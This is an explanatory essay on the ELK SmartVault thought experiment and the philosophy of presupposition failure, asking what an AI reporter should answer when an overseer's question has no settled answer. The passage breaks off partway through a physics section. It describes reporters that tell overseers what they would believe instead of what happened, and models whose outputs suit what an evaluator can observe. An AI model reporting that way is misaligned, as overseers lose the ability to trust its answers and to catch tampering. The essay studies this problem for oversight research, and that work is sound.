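# When an overseer's question rests on an outdated picture of the world

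## An overseer, an AI system and a diamond in a vault

In research on AI safety, an overseer is a person who asks an AI system questions to decide whether the system's plans are acceptable. The overseer asks in everyday words, such as whether an object is still in a room or whether anybody has touched a camera. The system answers from its own internal model of the world, which may not use the same categories as the overseer's words. When the categories differ, a question that looks like a simple yes-or-no matter may have no clear answer. Deciding what the system should say then is partly an engineering problem and partly an old problem in the philosophy of language.

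A well-known setting for such questions is a vault with a diamond in it. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend, introduced it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The paper uses the vault to pose a problem about honesty, but it also raises a problem about meaning, mostly in the appendices and footnotes.

### The SmartVault

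The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond from thieves. It has many sensors and actuators (parts that move or switch things), and the owner can't operate them well enough to stop a sophisticated robbery, so an AI system operates them instead. The system's central part is a *predictor*, a learned model that takes in what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show next if the vault carried out those actions.

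People rate predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. To plan, the system searches for the actions that lead to the best-rated video, and the vault carries them out. The people only have to recognise a good outcome, so they don't need to understand the actions.

This is also the weak point, because some action sequences that end with a diamond on film protect the diamond, while others put a fake in its place or tamper with the camera, and the ratings don't distinguish between them. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that they would work against sufficiently sophisticated plans. They also think that an owner who has to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from the system guarding it is in a bad position even if the sensors work.

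Their alternative is to ask the AI system about the diamond. Suppose the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond because it has calculated that a thief will put a screen in front of the lens. The theft must then be represented somewhere in its calculations, even though the video doesn't show it. They therefore add a *reporter*, a second output branch that uses the predictor's calculations about what is happening in the room to answer questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is "no", the overseer can reject the plan, even without ever learning how the theft worked.

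This is the "latent knowledge" of the title. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" has no formal definition of knowledge and relies on signs of it, roughly that some feature of the predictor's computation correlates with the fact and that this correlation improves the predictor's forecasts.

### Solid bodies and atoms

A *world model* is whatever inside a person or system represents how things are and supports predictions about what will happen next. Its *ontology* is the kinds of things, properties and relations it uses to describe the world. Two world models with very different ontologies can predict the same video equally well.

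People think about a vault in terms of solid bodies. A diamond has edges, sits in one place, and remains the same diamond all day if nobody interferes. A system might instead think in terms of atoms, each with a position and a velocity, or in terms of fields, which are quantities that have a value at every point in space. Such a model doesn't include the diamond as an object, only a region where a great many carbon atoms sit in a regular lattice. The model can still predict every pixel of the camera image, but to answer a question about the diamond, the reporter has to translate from atoms to the overseer's word. This is usually easy, because the reporter can answer "yes" if the right sort of lattice is on the pedestal.

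*ARC's first technical report*, the short note that announced the Alignment Research Center's 2021 work, described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A *superseded ontology* is one that has been replaced by a more accurate ontology but that people still use to ask their questions. For example, people still talk about solid bodies with sharp edges, although physics no longer describes objects that way.

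Christiano and colleagues treat the atoms as a useful illustration but don't expect the real mismatch to look like that. They think a deep disagreement about physics is unlikely. They can imagine a system with coarser concepts than ours, which predicts how societies behave from principles about how ideas spread, without referring to individual people. They worry most about messy mismatches, where the system's internal categories are neither finer nor coarser than human ones and a human might not recognise them as categories at all. The atoms example may be tidier than the real case, but it lets a reader see roughly which of the system's concepts should correspond to which human ones.

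### Two reporters

To define precisely what a reporter does, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supposes that the human and the predictor both reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where the probability of each variable depends on the variables that point to it. The human's net might contain one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might contain a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. A *direct translator* computes the human's variable from the predictor's variables. It searches the points for the diamond, checks which of the human's places contains it, and reports that place. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as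 its answer.

Let *z* be the full state of the predictor's model and *v* be everything a human could look at, meaning the actions and the video. The direct translator computes its answer from *z*, while the human simulator computes its answer from *v*. Many different states *z* go with the same *v*. If two of those states differ in what happened to the diamond, the direct translator can give a different answer for each, but the human simulator must give the same answer for both. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) gives a simple pair of such worlds, with the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

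| What happens in the vault | What the camera shows | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays safe | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it behind a hacked camera | A diamond | "Yes" | "No" |

The overseer wants the direct translator but has no obvious way to get it. People can train a reporter only on cases they can judge for themselves, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and every attempt at tampering is obvious. The two reporters give the same answers in those cases, so the training data don't favor either one. If people mislabel some of the data, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator because it reproduces their mistakes.

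In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that could handle every counterexample known at the time. The center received 197 proposals, awarded $274,000 in prizes and honorable mentions, and then described further counterexamples to the main families of ideas. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the center's executive director says it now plans to look for mechanistic explanations of why neural networks behave as they do. He gives the plan's most ambitious goals about a 10% chance of success before AI systems make the work obsolete.

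*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies this distinction to language models. It starts from the worry that a model may have internal features that track the truth while its outputs suit whatever an evaluator can observe. It proposes training the model under many different qualities of oversight, so that at deployment people can ask for the answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator.

### An answer withheld and an answer missing

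An ideal evaluator would correctly answer "no" in the second row of the table, as would anyone who had watched the theft from inside the room. The overseer lacks information that the predictor has, and the difficulty is getting the reporter to reveal it.

In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues mention a slower theft, in which someone replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years. By the end, none of the original matter is on the pedestal. But the pedestal was never empty, nobody carried a stone out of the door, and the object there has the same shape and sparkle as the one the owner bought. The owner could have a complete record of where every atom was at every moment and still not know whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. No further fact about the vault would settle this, because the question relies on a way of thinking about objects that people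 developed without having to deal with such cases.

That gives a rough test for telling the two problems apart. If the overseer would know the answer after seeing everything that happened, the answer exists and the system may be *withholding* it. If the overseer would still have no good reason to pick "yes" over "no" after seeing and understanding everything, the answer is *missing*. In many of these latter cases, the question assumes something that isn't true, which philosophers call presupposition failure.

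The direct translator doesn't help when an answer is missing. It is designed to fill in the human's variable, so it must give that variable some value for the slow theft, and the design doesn't settle which. Christiano and colleagues write in another note that they can't specify precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why such functions should exist. Their working idea is that both world models predict well because both somehow correspond to reality, so a translation could run from the predictor's model to reality and from there to the human's model. This is reasonable as long as the human's term corresponds to exactly one thing in reality. Christiano and colleagues noticed the harder cases but set them aside and limited their work to questions with unambiguous answers.

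An essay on the forum LessWrong, *core assumptions of elk*, argues that the vault problem assumes "diamond" is a natural concept for both the human and the predictor, however alien the predictor is in other ways. Without that overlap, the essay says, there might be no natural difference between a direct translator and a human simulator, and the problem would have no solution. It adds that a predictor might model the world atom by atom and never use the idea of a stable clump of atoms, even if that idea would be useful to it.

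The overseer's question can still have an answer in this last case. A reporter could pick out the clump from the positions of the atoms, much as a person can find a face in a grid of pixels. This might take a long time and the result might be hard to check, but the right answer would still be "yes" if the clump were on the pedestal and "no" if a thief had it. The question has no answer only when equally good ways to apply the overseer's word give different answers, or when there is no acceptable way to apply it.

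It matters which of the two problems an overseer has, because progress on one need not help with the other. In 2021 the reporter was a thought experiment, and researchers have since built something fairly close to it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes on its way from input to output. They run the model under inspection on some text, copy out its activations, and add them to the oracle's own activations at placeholder positions in a prompt that ends with a question. (The oracle and the model under inspection can be near-twins: *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a set-up in which they share all their weights except for two small add-on sets, one for each.)

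One test used twenty models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle got the word right 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that also looked inside the model. On another test, in which models followed an encoded instruction without revealing it, the figures were 59% and 52%. These are real gains, but an overseer could hardly rely on a reporter that misses the secret word about four times out of five.

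The gains were also measured only on withheld answers. Each of those models had a definite secret, which let the experimenters score the replies. Part of the oracle's training also consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true, which leave no room to reply that neither answer fits. Even an oracle that found the secret every time would have no instructions for answering a question about a diamond whose atoms someone has replaced.

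It would also be unsafe for such an oracle to guess between "yes" and "no". If it answers "yes" about the slow theft, the overseer may approve a plan under which somebody steals every atom of the diamond. Answering "no" whenever some of the matter had changed would lead the overseer to reject harmless plans over a few stray atoms.

When the overseer's question has no settled answer, a system could reply in three main ways. It could extend the old concept to the new case with a rule that keeps every answer already settled. It could rescue the concept by applying it to whatever plays the same part in the better model. This is in the spirit of Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, which sets out the principle that new theories of what things consist of should not, by default, change what people value. Or it could give a corrective answer, telling the overseer that the question rests on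 a false assumption instead of choosing "yes" or "no".

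## What a question presupposes, and what happens when that is false

If a meeting never took place, the question "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" has no good yes-or-no answer. "Yes" is wrong, "no" suggests that too few people came, and the useful reply is that there was no meeting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* uses this example to illustrate definitions that the logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel published in 1976. A *direct answer* "completely, but just completely, answers the question", whether or not it is true. Here the two direct answers are that there was a quorum and that there wasn't. A question's *presuppositions* are the statements that must be true, as a matter of logic, for it to have a true direct answer, so this question presupposes that the meeting happened. A *corrective answer* denies one of the presuppositions. "The meeting did not take place"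 is a corrective answer, and most theorists don't count it as a direct one.

Statements have presuppositions too. Karttunen (1973), in *Presuppositions of Compound Sentences*, credits the philosopher Bas van Fraassen with this definition: a statement A presupposes a statement B if and only if B is true whenever A is either true or false. So if B is false, A is neither true nor false.

Presupposition is stronger than *entailment*, which only requires B to be true whenever A is true. "The diamond is still in the vault" entails that no thief has taken the diamond, and it presupposes that there is a diamond. People who deny the statement drop the claim about thieves but still seem to assume that the diamond exists. So do people who say "Perhaps the diamond is still in the vault" or "If the diamond is still in the vault, we can go home". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition*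 (2011) treats the survival of an assumption across such sentences as the hallmark of a presupposition. It recommends testing several kinds of sentence, because some ordinary inferences survive "not" but not "if".

The direct answers to a yes-or-no question are a statement A and its negation, not-A. Suppose not-A is false when A is true, true when A is false, and neither when A is neither. Then one of the two answers is true exactly when A is true or false, so the question presupposes whatever A presupposes under the definitions for questions and statements.

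### Six assumptions in one question

"Is the diamond still in the vault?" has at least six presuppositions, and each could turn out to be false.

| What the question assumes | Words that bring it in | A case in which it is false |
|---|---|---|
| There is exactly one diamond that the overseer means | "the diamond" | The owner bought a piece of glass |
| The diamond was in the vault earlier | "still" | The courier never delivered it |
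| There is an answer to whether something here now is that same diamond | "still", said of a lasting object | Someone has replaced its atoms one by one |
| There is a vault, and it has an inside | "in the vault" | An explosion has flattened the walls |
| The diamond is in one place | "in" | Half of the stone is in the vault and half is in a thief's bag |
| The overseer and the vault share a single "now" | "is" | The vault is on a distant spacecraft, moving fast relative to the overseer |

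In linguistics, a *trigger* is a word or construction that introduces a presupposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists phrases with "the" and verbs like "stop" and "continue" as triggers. For example, "China has stopped stockpiling metals" presupposes that China used to stockpile them. "Still" works in much the same way, so a reader could find the first two assumptions in the table from the wording, without knowing anything about diamonds.

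The assumptions about identity and about "now" are harder to find, because they are part of the overseer's basic picture of the world. The one about "now" came to light through the theory of relativity, which showed that observers in relative motion can disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. Nobody could have noticed that assumption by studying grammar.

Such an assumption can also be false without doing any harm. If the diamond sits in the vault all year, the answer is "yes" on every reasonable choice of "now". Strictly, then, the question requires only that all reasonable choices of "now" give the same answer, not that there be just one. Similarly, the overseer doesn't need an exact theory of what makes a diamond the same diamond over time, as long as every sensible theory agrees about this one.

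Overseers also take for granted many things that their questions don't depend on. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker (1973) argued for a notion of presupposition based on the beliefs, intentions and expectations of the people who use a sentence, and not on its meaning alone. An overseer who asks whether the diamond is in the vault probably assumes that if it is, no thief has it. If a thief is hiding inside the vault with the diamond in his pocket, that assumption is false, but "yes" is still a true answer, though a badly misleading one. A good reporter would mention the thief. The overseer could still fix the problem by asking a better question in the same vocabulary, which isn't possible when the vocabulary itself is at fault.

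### Russell and Strawson on missing objects

All of this relies on a particular reading of "no". If "no" could mean merely that "yes" isn't true, then one of the two answers would be true whatever happened. By Belnap and Steel's definition, yes-or-no questions would then presuppose nothing except truths of logic. Someone could even truthfully answer "no" when asked whether a meeting that never happened had a quorum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "answer" is a technical notion that can differ between theories, and the difference matters here. Whether "no" can have this weaker meaning is closely tied to an old dispute about statements whose subject doesn't exist.

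Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, set out the puzzle with the present King of France, at a time when France was a republic. By the law of excluded middle, either he is bald or he is not bald. But he wouldn't appear on a list of all the bald things or on a list of all the things that aren't bald. (Russell's joke was that Hegelians, being fond of a synthesis, would probably conclude that he wears a wig.)

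His solution was to say that "the present King of France" doesn't stand for anything by itself. The whole sentence means that one and only one thing is now King of France, and that this thing is bald. For the vault, let *D*(*x*) mean that *x* is the owner's diamond and *V*(*x*) that *x* is in the vault. "The diamond is in the vault" then becomes:

∃*x* ( *D*(*x*) ∧ ∀*y* ( *D*(*y*) → *y* = *x* ) ∧ *V*(*x*) )

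In words, exactly one thing is the owner's diamond, and it is in the vault. If the owner only ever had a piece of glass, nothing satisfies *D*, so the statement is false rather than neither true nor false.

The word "not" can now go in two places. "The diamond is not in the vault" can mean that there is exactly one diamond and it is outside the vault, which is false if there is no diamond. Or it can mean that the whole claim "there is exactly one diamond and it is in the vault" is false, which is true if there is no diamond. Russell said that "the diamond" has a *primary occurrence* in the first reading and a *secondary occurrence* in the second. The law of excluded middle still holds, because a statement and its denial in the second sense can't both be false.

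The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1950 that this misdescribes how people use such sentences. According to Cohen's (2008) lecture notes on the dispute, Strawson held that a speaker must first identify something and then attribute a property to it. If there is nothing to identify, the speaker hasn't attributed a property to anything, even falsely. On this view, "The king of France is wise" is neither true nor false, and the question of whether he is wise doesn't arise.

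Strawson's view requires a logic that can handle statements of this kind, and van Fraassen (1966) developed one in *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic*. In this logic, a simple statement has a truth value if and only if every name in it refers to something, so "Pegasus has a white hind leg" has no truth value. Van Fraassen says he can think of many artificial ways to give it one, but no plausible reason to call it true or false.

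He also argues that such *truth-value gaps* do less damage to logic than people had supposed. An argument is valid if its conclusion would be true were its premises true. Take the argument that Mortimer is a man, that if he is a man he is mortal, and that he is therefore mortal. If there is no Mortimer, the first premise isn't true, but this is no more of a threat to the argument's validity than any other way in which a premise can fail to be true. (For compound statements he uses a method called supervaluation, which is also one way to extend an old concept to new cases.)

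Van Fraassen mentions that some logicians have handled truth-value gaps by treating the troublesome sentences as "don't cares" and giving them truth values arbitrarily, so that standard methods apply. Gottlob Frege did something similar when he let "the King of France" stand for the empty class, a procedure that Russell called "plainly artificial". This is fine in a proof, where nobody acts on the arbitrary value, but an overseer does act on the answers. A direct translator would have to fill the gap by convention, and the overseer would have no way to tell that answer from one that reported a fact.

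### A pair of questions

The dispute has a practical consequence for an overseer, who could ask about the same plan with either "Is the diamond still in the vault?" or "Has the diamond left the vault?" The two questions normally get opposite answers, but not if the stone was glass all along.

| What has happened | "Is the diamond still in the vault?" | "Has the diamond left the vault?" |
|---|---|---|
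| The diamond is safe | "Yes" | "No" |
| A thief has taken the diamond | "No" | "Yes" |
| There was only ever a piece of glass, on Russell's analysis | "No" | "No" |
| There was only ever a piece of glass, on Strawson's analysis | Neither | Neither |

On Russell's analysis, if there is no diamond, the reporter can truthfully answer "no" to both "Is the diamond still in the vault?" and "Has the diamond left the vault?", because a "yes" to either would assert that there is a diamond. An overseer who asked the first question would conclude that somebody was going to steal the diamond and reject the plan, while an overseer who asked the second would conclude that it was safe and approve the same plan.

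Overseers are misled by a "no" because they hear it with the presupposition left in place, as listeners normally do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how people *accommodate* presuppositions: when a sentence takes something for granted that hasn't come up before, the listener usually just adds it to what everyone is assuming. Listeners also prefer to add it to the conversation as a whole, and studies of how quickly people process the different readings support this. When they hear "The diamond has not left the vault", they therefore assume that there is a diamond, and only then apply the "not". A "no" doesn't mislead them in this way if the speaker goes on to deny the assumption openly, as in the encyclopedia's example of a reply to somebody who asks whether the knave stole the tarts, "Certainly not: there is no knave here."

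One can accept all this and still think, as Russell did, that he and Strawson were arguing about a word. Tensmeyer, in *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work*, quotes Russell's reply that the use of "false" is "purely a verbal question", and agrees with him on that point, but not that it is all they disagree about. Many followers of Strawson also recognise two kinds of negation. When a sentence is neither true nor false, one kind makes its negation neither true nor false as well, while the other makes its negation true. They too can therefore allow a sense in which "The diamond is not in the vault" is true when there is no diamond. An overseer doesn't have to decide whether to say "false" or "neither true nor false", but it matters that a bare "no" doesn't show which kind of negation the reporter is using.

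Duží and Číhalová, in *Questions, Answers and Presuppositions*, agree with Frege and Strawson that the main test for a presupposition is whether it still holds when the sentence is negated. They conclude that a question with an untrue presupposition has no unambiguous direct answer, and that the adequate complete answer is the negation of the presupposition. The pair of questions supports them, since "there is no diamond" leads to the same conclusion whichever question the overseer asked.

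The pair of questions can also serve as a simple check on a reporter. If there is exactly one diamond, it was in the vault earlier, and it is now in one definite place, then it is either still inside or it has left. If the answer to both questions is truly "no", at least one of those assumptions must be false, and the overseer would know to stop and investigate even without knowing which.

This check catches only a reporter that uses "no" in Russell's permissive way. A reporter that fills every gap with a default value might answer "yes" to the question about staying and "no" to the question about leaving, which would look normal. Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence that the assumptions hold. A reporter trained only on cases with a real diamond would also have learned that the two questions get opposite answers, and might keep giving opposite answers when there is no diamond.

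### When "no" still seems right

Strawson's analysis fits some examples much better than others. In 1964 he conceded that "The exhibition was visited yesterday by the king of France" strikes people as plainly false, although it also presupposes a king who doesn't exist. He thought the difference depended on what a sentence is about. A sentence about the king of France has no subject to describe, but this one is about the exhibition, which does exist, and it falsely includes the king among the visitors.

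A lecture handout by Holton (2005) gives the counterexample of someone pointing at an empty chair and saying "The King of France is sitting in that chair". The sentence seems to be about the king, yet it also seems false. Holton then gives a different explanation, from the linguist Kai von Fintel, that people judge a sentence with a false presupposition to be false if they would still reject it after coming to believe the presupposition. Somebody who came to believe that France had a king would still see that the chair was empty, but would have no such independent reason to reject the claim that he was bald. Yablo's *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* quotes von Fintel's summary that sentences like the one about the chair misdescribe the world in two ways.

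Suppose an overseer asks whether the diamond is in a particular drawer, but the drawer is empty and there was never a diamond. "No" is a natural reply, and it would still be correct if there turned out to be a diamond after all. Now suppose a piece of glass is on the pedestal in the vault, and the overseer asks whether the diamond is still in the vault. If the overseer came to believe there was a diamond, they might decide that the stone on the pedestal was real, in which case the diamond is still there. Or they might decide that there had been a second stone, which must be gone. Their new belief wouldn't settle which conclusion is right, so "no" has no independent support.

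Von Fintel's test therefore helps a reporter tell which questions it can safely answer with "no". The test is not a complete guide, because people may revise their beliefs in different ways, particularly if several presuppositions are false at once. Even the safe "no" about the drawer leaves the overseer believing that there is a diamond somewhere. This may not matter if the overseer only wants to know whether to lock the drawer, but it matters a good deal if they go on to search the other drawers.

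Yablo goes further and claims, exaggerating for effect as he says, that presupposition failure is an opportunity for natural language rather than a problem. In his own opening, he announces that he will talk about the problem of presupposition failure, then says there is no such problem, and his audience has no trouble with the announcement. This is a fair point about conversation, where listeners can hear the next sentence and adjust. It is less reassuring when an overseer gets a one-word answer and then approves or rejects a plan.

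### Ignorance, ambiguity, vagueness and unawareness

A yes-or-no question can be hard to answer for reasons other than a false presupposition, and it would be a mistake to treat all hard questions alike.

Suppose the power fails and the predictor gives a 60% chance that the diamond is in the vault. The diamond is either there or not, and more evidence would settle the matter. This is ordinary ignorance, so "I don't know, but probably" is an honest reply. It would be a bad reply about the piece of glass, because it would lead the overseer to look for an answer that doesn't exist. For the same reason, a reporter shouldn't report a failed presupposition as a 50% probability.

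A question is ambiguous if its words have more than one meaning and the answer depends on which one the speaker intended. "The vault" could mean the strongroom or the whole building. If a guard has moved the diamond to an office down the corridor, it is out of the strongroom but still in the building. The question has a clear answer on either meaning, and the reporter can ask which one the overseer meant. Ambiguity can also hide whether a presupposition has failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?" If the speaker only wants to know whether Jones lives in any of the three, "no" is a direct answer. If the speaker assumes that he lives in one of them and wants to know which, "none of them" is a corrective answer.

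Suppose a robot carrying the diamond out of the vault stops with it on the threshold. There is exactly one diamond, it was in the vault earlier, and everyone knows its position to a fraction of a millimetre, but "in" has no sharp boundary. This is vagueness, and the reporter can just say how far across the threshold the diamond is. Moving the diamond slightly either way would make the answer clear again, whereas moving a piece of glass around the vault would never settle where the diamond was. Two "no" answers to the paired questions can also be a sign of vagueness, since a cautious reporter might well answer "no" to both when the diamond isn't clearly inside and hasn't clearly left.

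Unawareness is different from ignorance. An overseer who wonders whether someone has dug a tunnel, and can't tell, is ignorant, whereas one who has never thought of a tunnel is unaware. An unaware overseer's question can still have a clear answer. If a thief has taken the diamond out through a tunnel, the answer to "Is the diamond still in the vault?" is "no", and the overseer can understand that without imagining the tunnel. An overseer may also know all about the slow theft and still have a question with no clear answer.

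Unawareness and presupposition failure will often occur together. People who have never thought of replacing a diamond's atoms can't notice that their question assumes nobody has done it. They won't ask a follow-up question, so the reporter would have to raise the matter unprompted.

The slow theft is harder to classify than the piece of glass, because there is a real diamond on the pedestal. At the halfway point, when half of the atoms are new, it looks like a case of vagueness. By the end, though, none of the facts are borderline, since all of the matter has gone and all of the shape remains. It also looks like ambiguity, as if "the same diamond" could mean the same matter or the same enduring shape. But asking the overseer which they meant may not help, because they may never have meant one rather than the other. The question presupposed, falsely in this case, that the diamond's matter,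 shape and unbroken history would stay together, as they do for practically every diamond anyone has owned. When they stay together, it makes no difference which of them people use to keep track of the diamond.

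## How a better model of the world can unsettle "is it still there?"

Once someone has replaced every atom of the diamond, its owner could fairly say either "My diamond is still there, though the atoms are new" or "My diamond is gone, and there's a copy in its place." Both descriptions fit what happened to the atoms, and neither misuses the word "diamond". With the piece of glass, by contrast, no account of the diamond's current location fits the facts.

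Let *w* be a complete state of the AI system's model, with nothing left uncertain. The overseer asks the question with a range of situations in mind. In each, there is one diamond that was in the vault earlier and is now in some particular place. One of these situations is an *acceptable description* of *w* if it describes *w* without misusing the overseer's words, and *D*(*w*) is the set of all acceptable descriptions of *w*. (This *D* is unrelated to the one in the formula for Russell's analysis, which stood for being the owner's diamond.) A yes-or-no question then falls into one of three cases.

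| What *D*(*w*) contains | The question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At least one description, and all of them give the same answer | is determinate | A thief has carried the diamond out |
| Nothing | fails | There was only ever a piece of glass |
| Descriptions that give different answers | is indeterminate | Someone has replaced every atom |

Nobody could write out *D*(*w*), so this is only a way of sorting cases, and it depends on what counts as misusing a word, which competent speakers disagree about. It still helps show where a disagreement lies. Anyone who thinks that the diamond plainly survives the slow theft has to claim that the owner who calls it gone is misusing the word, which is a claim about English usage rather than the diamond's physical makeup.

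The set doesn't measure doubt either. A predictor that can't tell whether a thief has come spreads its probability over several states *w*, but the question may be determinate in each.

In the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) gives a simple example of an empty set. He imagines a system with the goal of finding his sister, when he has no sister. Neither more searching nor a broader definition of "sister" will help.

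### Finer detail that changes nothing

Most improvements in a world model leave the overseer's question intact. Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor with one variable for each position in space. It is far more detailed than a person's idea of where the diamond is, but the direct translator only has to look up which place in the human's model contains the diamond.

Suppose the vault is 10 metres long, 10 metres wide and 4 metres high, and the predictor divides it into cubes a centimetre across. That makes 400 million cubes, and the answer is the same whichever one the diamond is in. The human's variable is a function *f* of the predictor's state. Each state has only one value of *f*, even though many states share the same value, so *D*(*w*) contains only the description *f*(*w*) and the question is determinate.

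Christiano and colleagues imagine adding more and more layers between the human's model of physics and the predictor's, from rigid bodies to molecules, then atoms, then fields. Each layer makes the direct translator longer, and at some point a reporter that imitates a human may be simpler to learn. This is a serious problem for training because it makes the answer harder to find, but the added layers don't change the answer.

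Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a program that stops finding diamond although the world still contains it. The article defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. At first, the program's model represents each carbon atom as a basic object of "type 6" with a list of the atoms bonded to it, so the program can find diamond by looking for type-6 objects with four type-6 neighbours. An improved model then represents atoms as nuclei surrounded by electrons. It has no type-6 objects, so the program finds no diamond.

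A person would say that a carbon atom had turned out to be a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and carry on. Arbital calls this step rebinding, and notes that nobody has a general formula for it. An agent that can't do it, because all its hypotheses must consist of indivisible atoms, might decide that the best explanation of nuclear physics is a giant computer, built from such atoms, that simulates nuclei. It would then try to make diamonds in the world outside the computer. The fault is in the program, since the people who asked for diamonds would still recognise one.

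Finer detail can, however, reveal a choice nobody knew existed. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Before anyone knew about neutrons, nobody could have asked whether a crystal of carbon-14 was really diamond. Arbital argues that the answer depends on what people wanted diamonds for, and that a new definition may settle such cases without anyone noticing. Defining diamond as carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours also strictly excludes the atoms on a diamond's surface, although in a small stone these are only something like one atom in ten million.

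If the stone on the pedestal is ordinary carbon, the diamond is still in the vault, whether or not carbon-14 or the outermost layer of atoms counts.

### Ten thousand billion billion atoms

A one-carat diamond weighs a fifth of a gram and contains about 10²² carbon atoms. If it loses a trillion of them, it has lost a ten-billionth of its mass, and nobody would say that the diamond had gone. People have never used "the diamond" to mean an exact collection of atoms, so that description doesn't belong in *D*(*w*), although a philosopher might insist that a different collection of atoms is a different object.

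If the losses continue, the question eventually becomes unclear. Suppose, using made-up figures, that sensible speakers would stop calling the stone the same diamond somewhere between 60% and 20% remaining. If 90% remains, the diamond is still in the vault on every acceptable description. If 5% remains, it is there on none of them, and at 40% it is there on some but not others. This is the ordinary vagueness of "the diamond". Knowing the exact number of atoms neither removes it nor makes it worse, since a jeweller who had never heard of atoms could raise the same doubt by breaking pieces off the stone with a hammer.

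Replacing the atoms raises a different problem. At one atom per second, a thief would need about 300 trillion years. Finishing in fifty years would mean swapping more than six trillion atoms every second. No human thief can do this, which helps explain why people have never had to decide whether the word "diamond" still applies in such a case. Christiano and colleagues call a quick swap of the diamond for a fake a central example of undetectable robbery, and the slow swap a "non-central" one. This seems to match how people would react. They would feel that something like robbery had happened, but they might not agree on whether the owner still had the diamond.

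The thief could also build a second stone by putting all the stolen atoms back in their original arrangement. The stone in the thief's bag would then have the original matter, while the stone on the pedestal would have the unbroken history. Either could reasonably be called the owner's diamond, and they are in different places.

Suppose that someone grinds the diamond to dust and leaves all the dust in the vault. If the grains are a thousandth of a millimetre across, there are nearly 60 billion of them, each with more than 100 billion atoms, and almost all of those atoms still have four carbon neighbours. By Arbital's definition, the vault holds as much diamond as before, to within a small fraction of a percent, but the owner would be unhappy because the stone is gone.

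Whether the question has a clear answer here depends on the overseer's range of situations. Most people know that things can be destroyed, and if the overseer's range includes "the diamond no longer exists", the answer is clearly "no". But the places in Christiano and colleagues' example are the vault, a robber's pack and out of the country. None of these describes a diamond that has stopped existing, so if they are the only options, *D*(*w*) is empty. A reporter that searched each position for diamond lattice would find plenty in the vault and might answer "Inside the SmartVault". This happens because the overseer's list was too short, not because the model is finer.

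The hardest case may be a diamond that someone takes apart atom by atom and later rebuilds from the same atoms in the same arrangement. Ordinary usage supports calling it either the same diamond or a new one, because the case resembles two others that people judge differently. When a repairer takes a watch apart and puts it back together, the customer gets the same watch back. But if somebody burned a diamond, collected the carbon and pressed it into a stone, most people would call it a new diamond.

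| What happens | Original atoms | Form of the stone | Unbroken history | "Is the diamond still in the vault?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion atoms go missing | Nearly all | Kept | Yes | "Yes" |
| A thief swaps it for another real diamond | None | Matched | No | "No" |
| Someone replaces it atom by atom | None | Kept | Yes | Indeterminate |
| Someone grinds it to dust in the vault | All | Lost | No | "No", if the overseer's range includes destruction |
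| Someone takes it apart and rebuilds it there | All | Restored | No | Indeterminate |

Commenters on the Alignment Forum essay *Implications of automated ontology identification* discuss the diamond that someone disassembles and reassembles. One side argues that without a true boundary between "yes" and "no", there is no fact for a reporter to get right and no basis for a guarantee of safety. The other side replies that the true answers need not cover every case, just as 1/*x* is well defined except at zero. This reply is convincing, since the rebuilt diamond gives no reason to doubt that a stone in a thief's car is out of the vault, but the reporter still has to recognise which cases are undefined.

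Whether a question is indeterminate depends on both the question and the state of the world, so other questions about the same situation can still have clear answers. After the slow theft, the answer to "Is there a diamond on the pedestal?" is yes. The answer to "Are the atoms that the owner bought still in the vault?" is no, as is the answer to "Has everyone left the stone alone?", which may be what the overseer cared about. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about a chair.

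### Is anything strictly in a vault?

So far, the word "in" has been unclear only for an object in the doorway. In everyday thinking, an object in the vault is wholly inside some bounded region of space. Physicists have struggled with this idea ever since they tried to combine quantum mechanics with special relativity, and *The localization problem* (Gale, 2025) reviews more than seventy years of their attempts.

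Malament (1996), in *In Defense of Dogma*, proved a particularly clear result about a single particle. His set-up assigns to each bounded region of space Δ, at a given moment, a mathematical operator *P*(Δ). It represents the claim that a detection experiment in that region would find the particle. He asks for four conditions:

- Moving the whole experiment to another place or time moves the claim along with it.
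- The particle's energy has a lowest possible value. Otherwise, as Malament puts it, one could run all the lights in Canada from it for a week, then for another week, and so on forever.
- An experiment can't find the particle in two separate regions at the same moment.
- If not even light could travel between two detection experiments, then performing one doesn't change the odds for the other. In the mathematics, the two operators *commute*, meaning that their order makes no difference.

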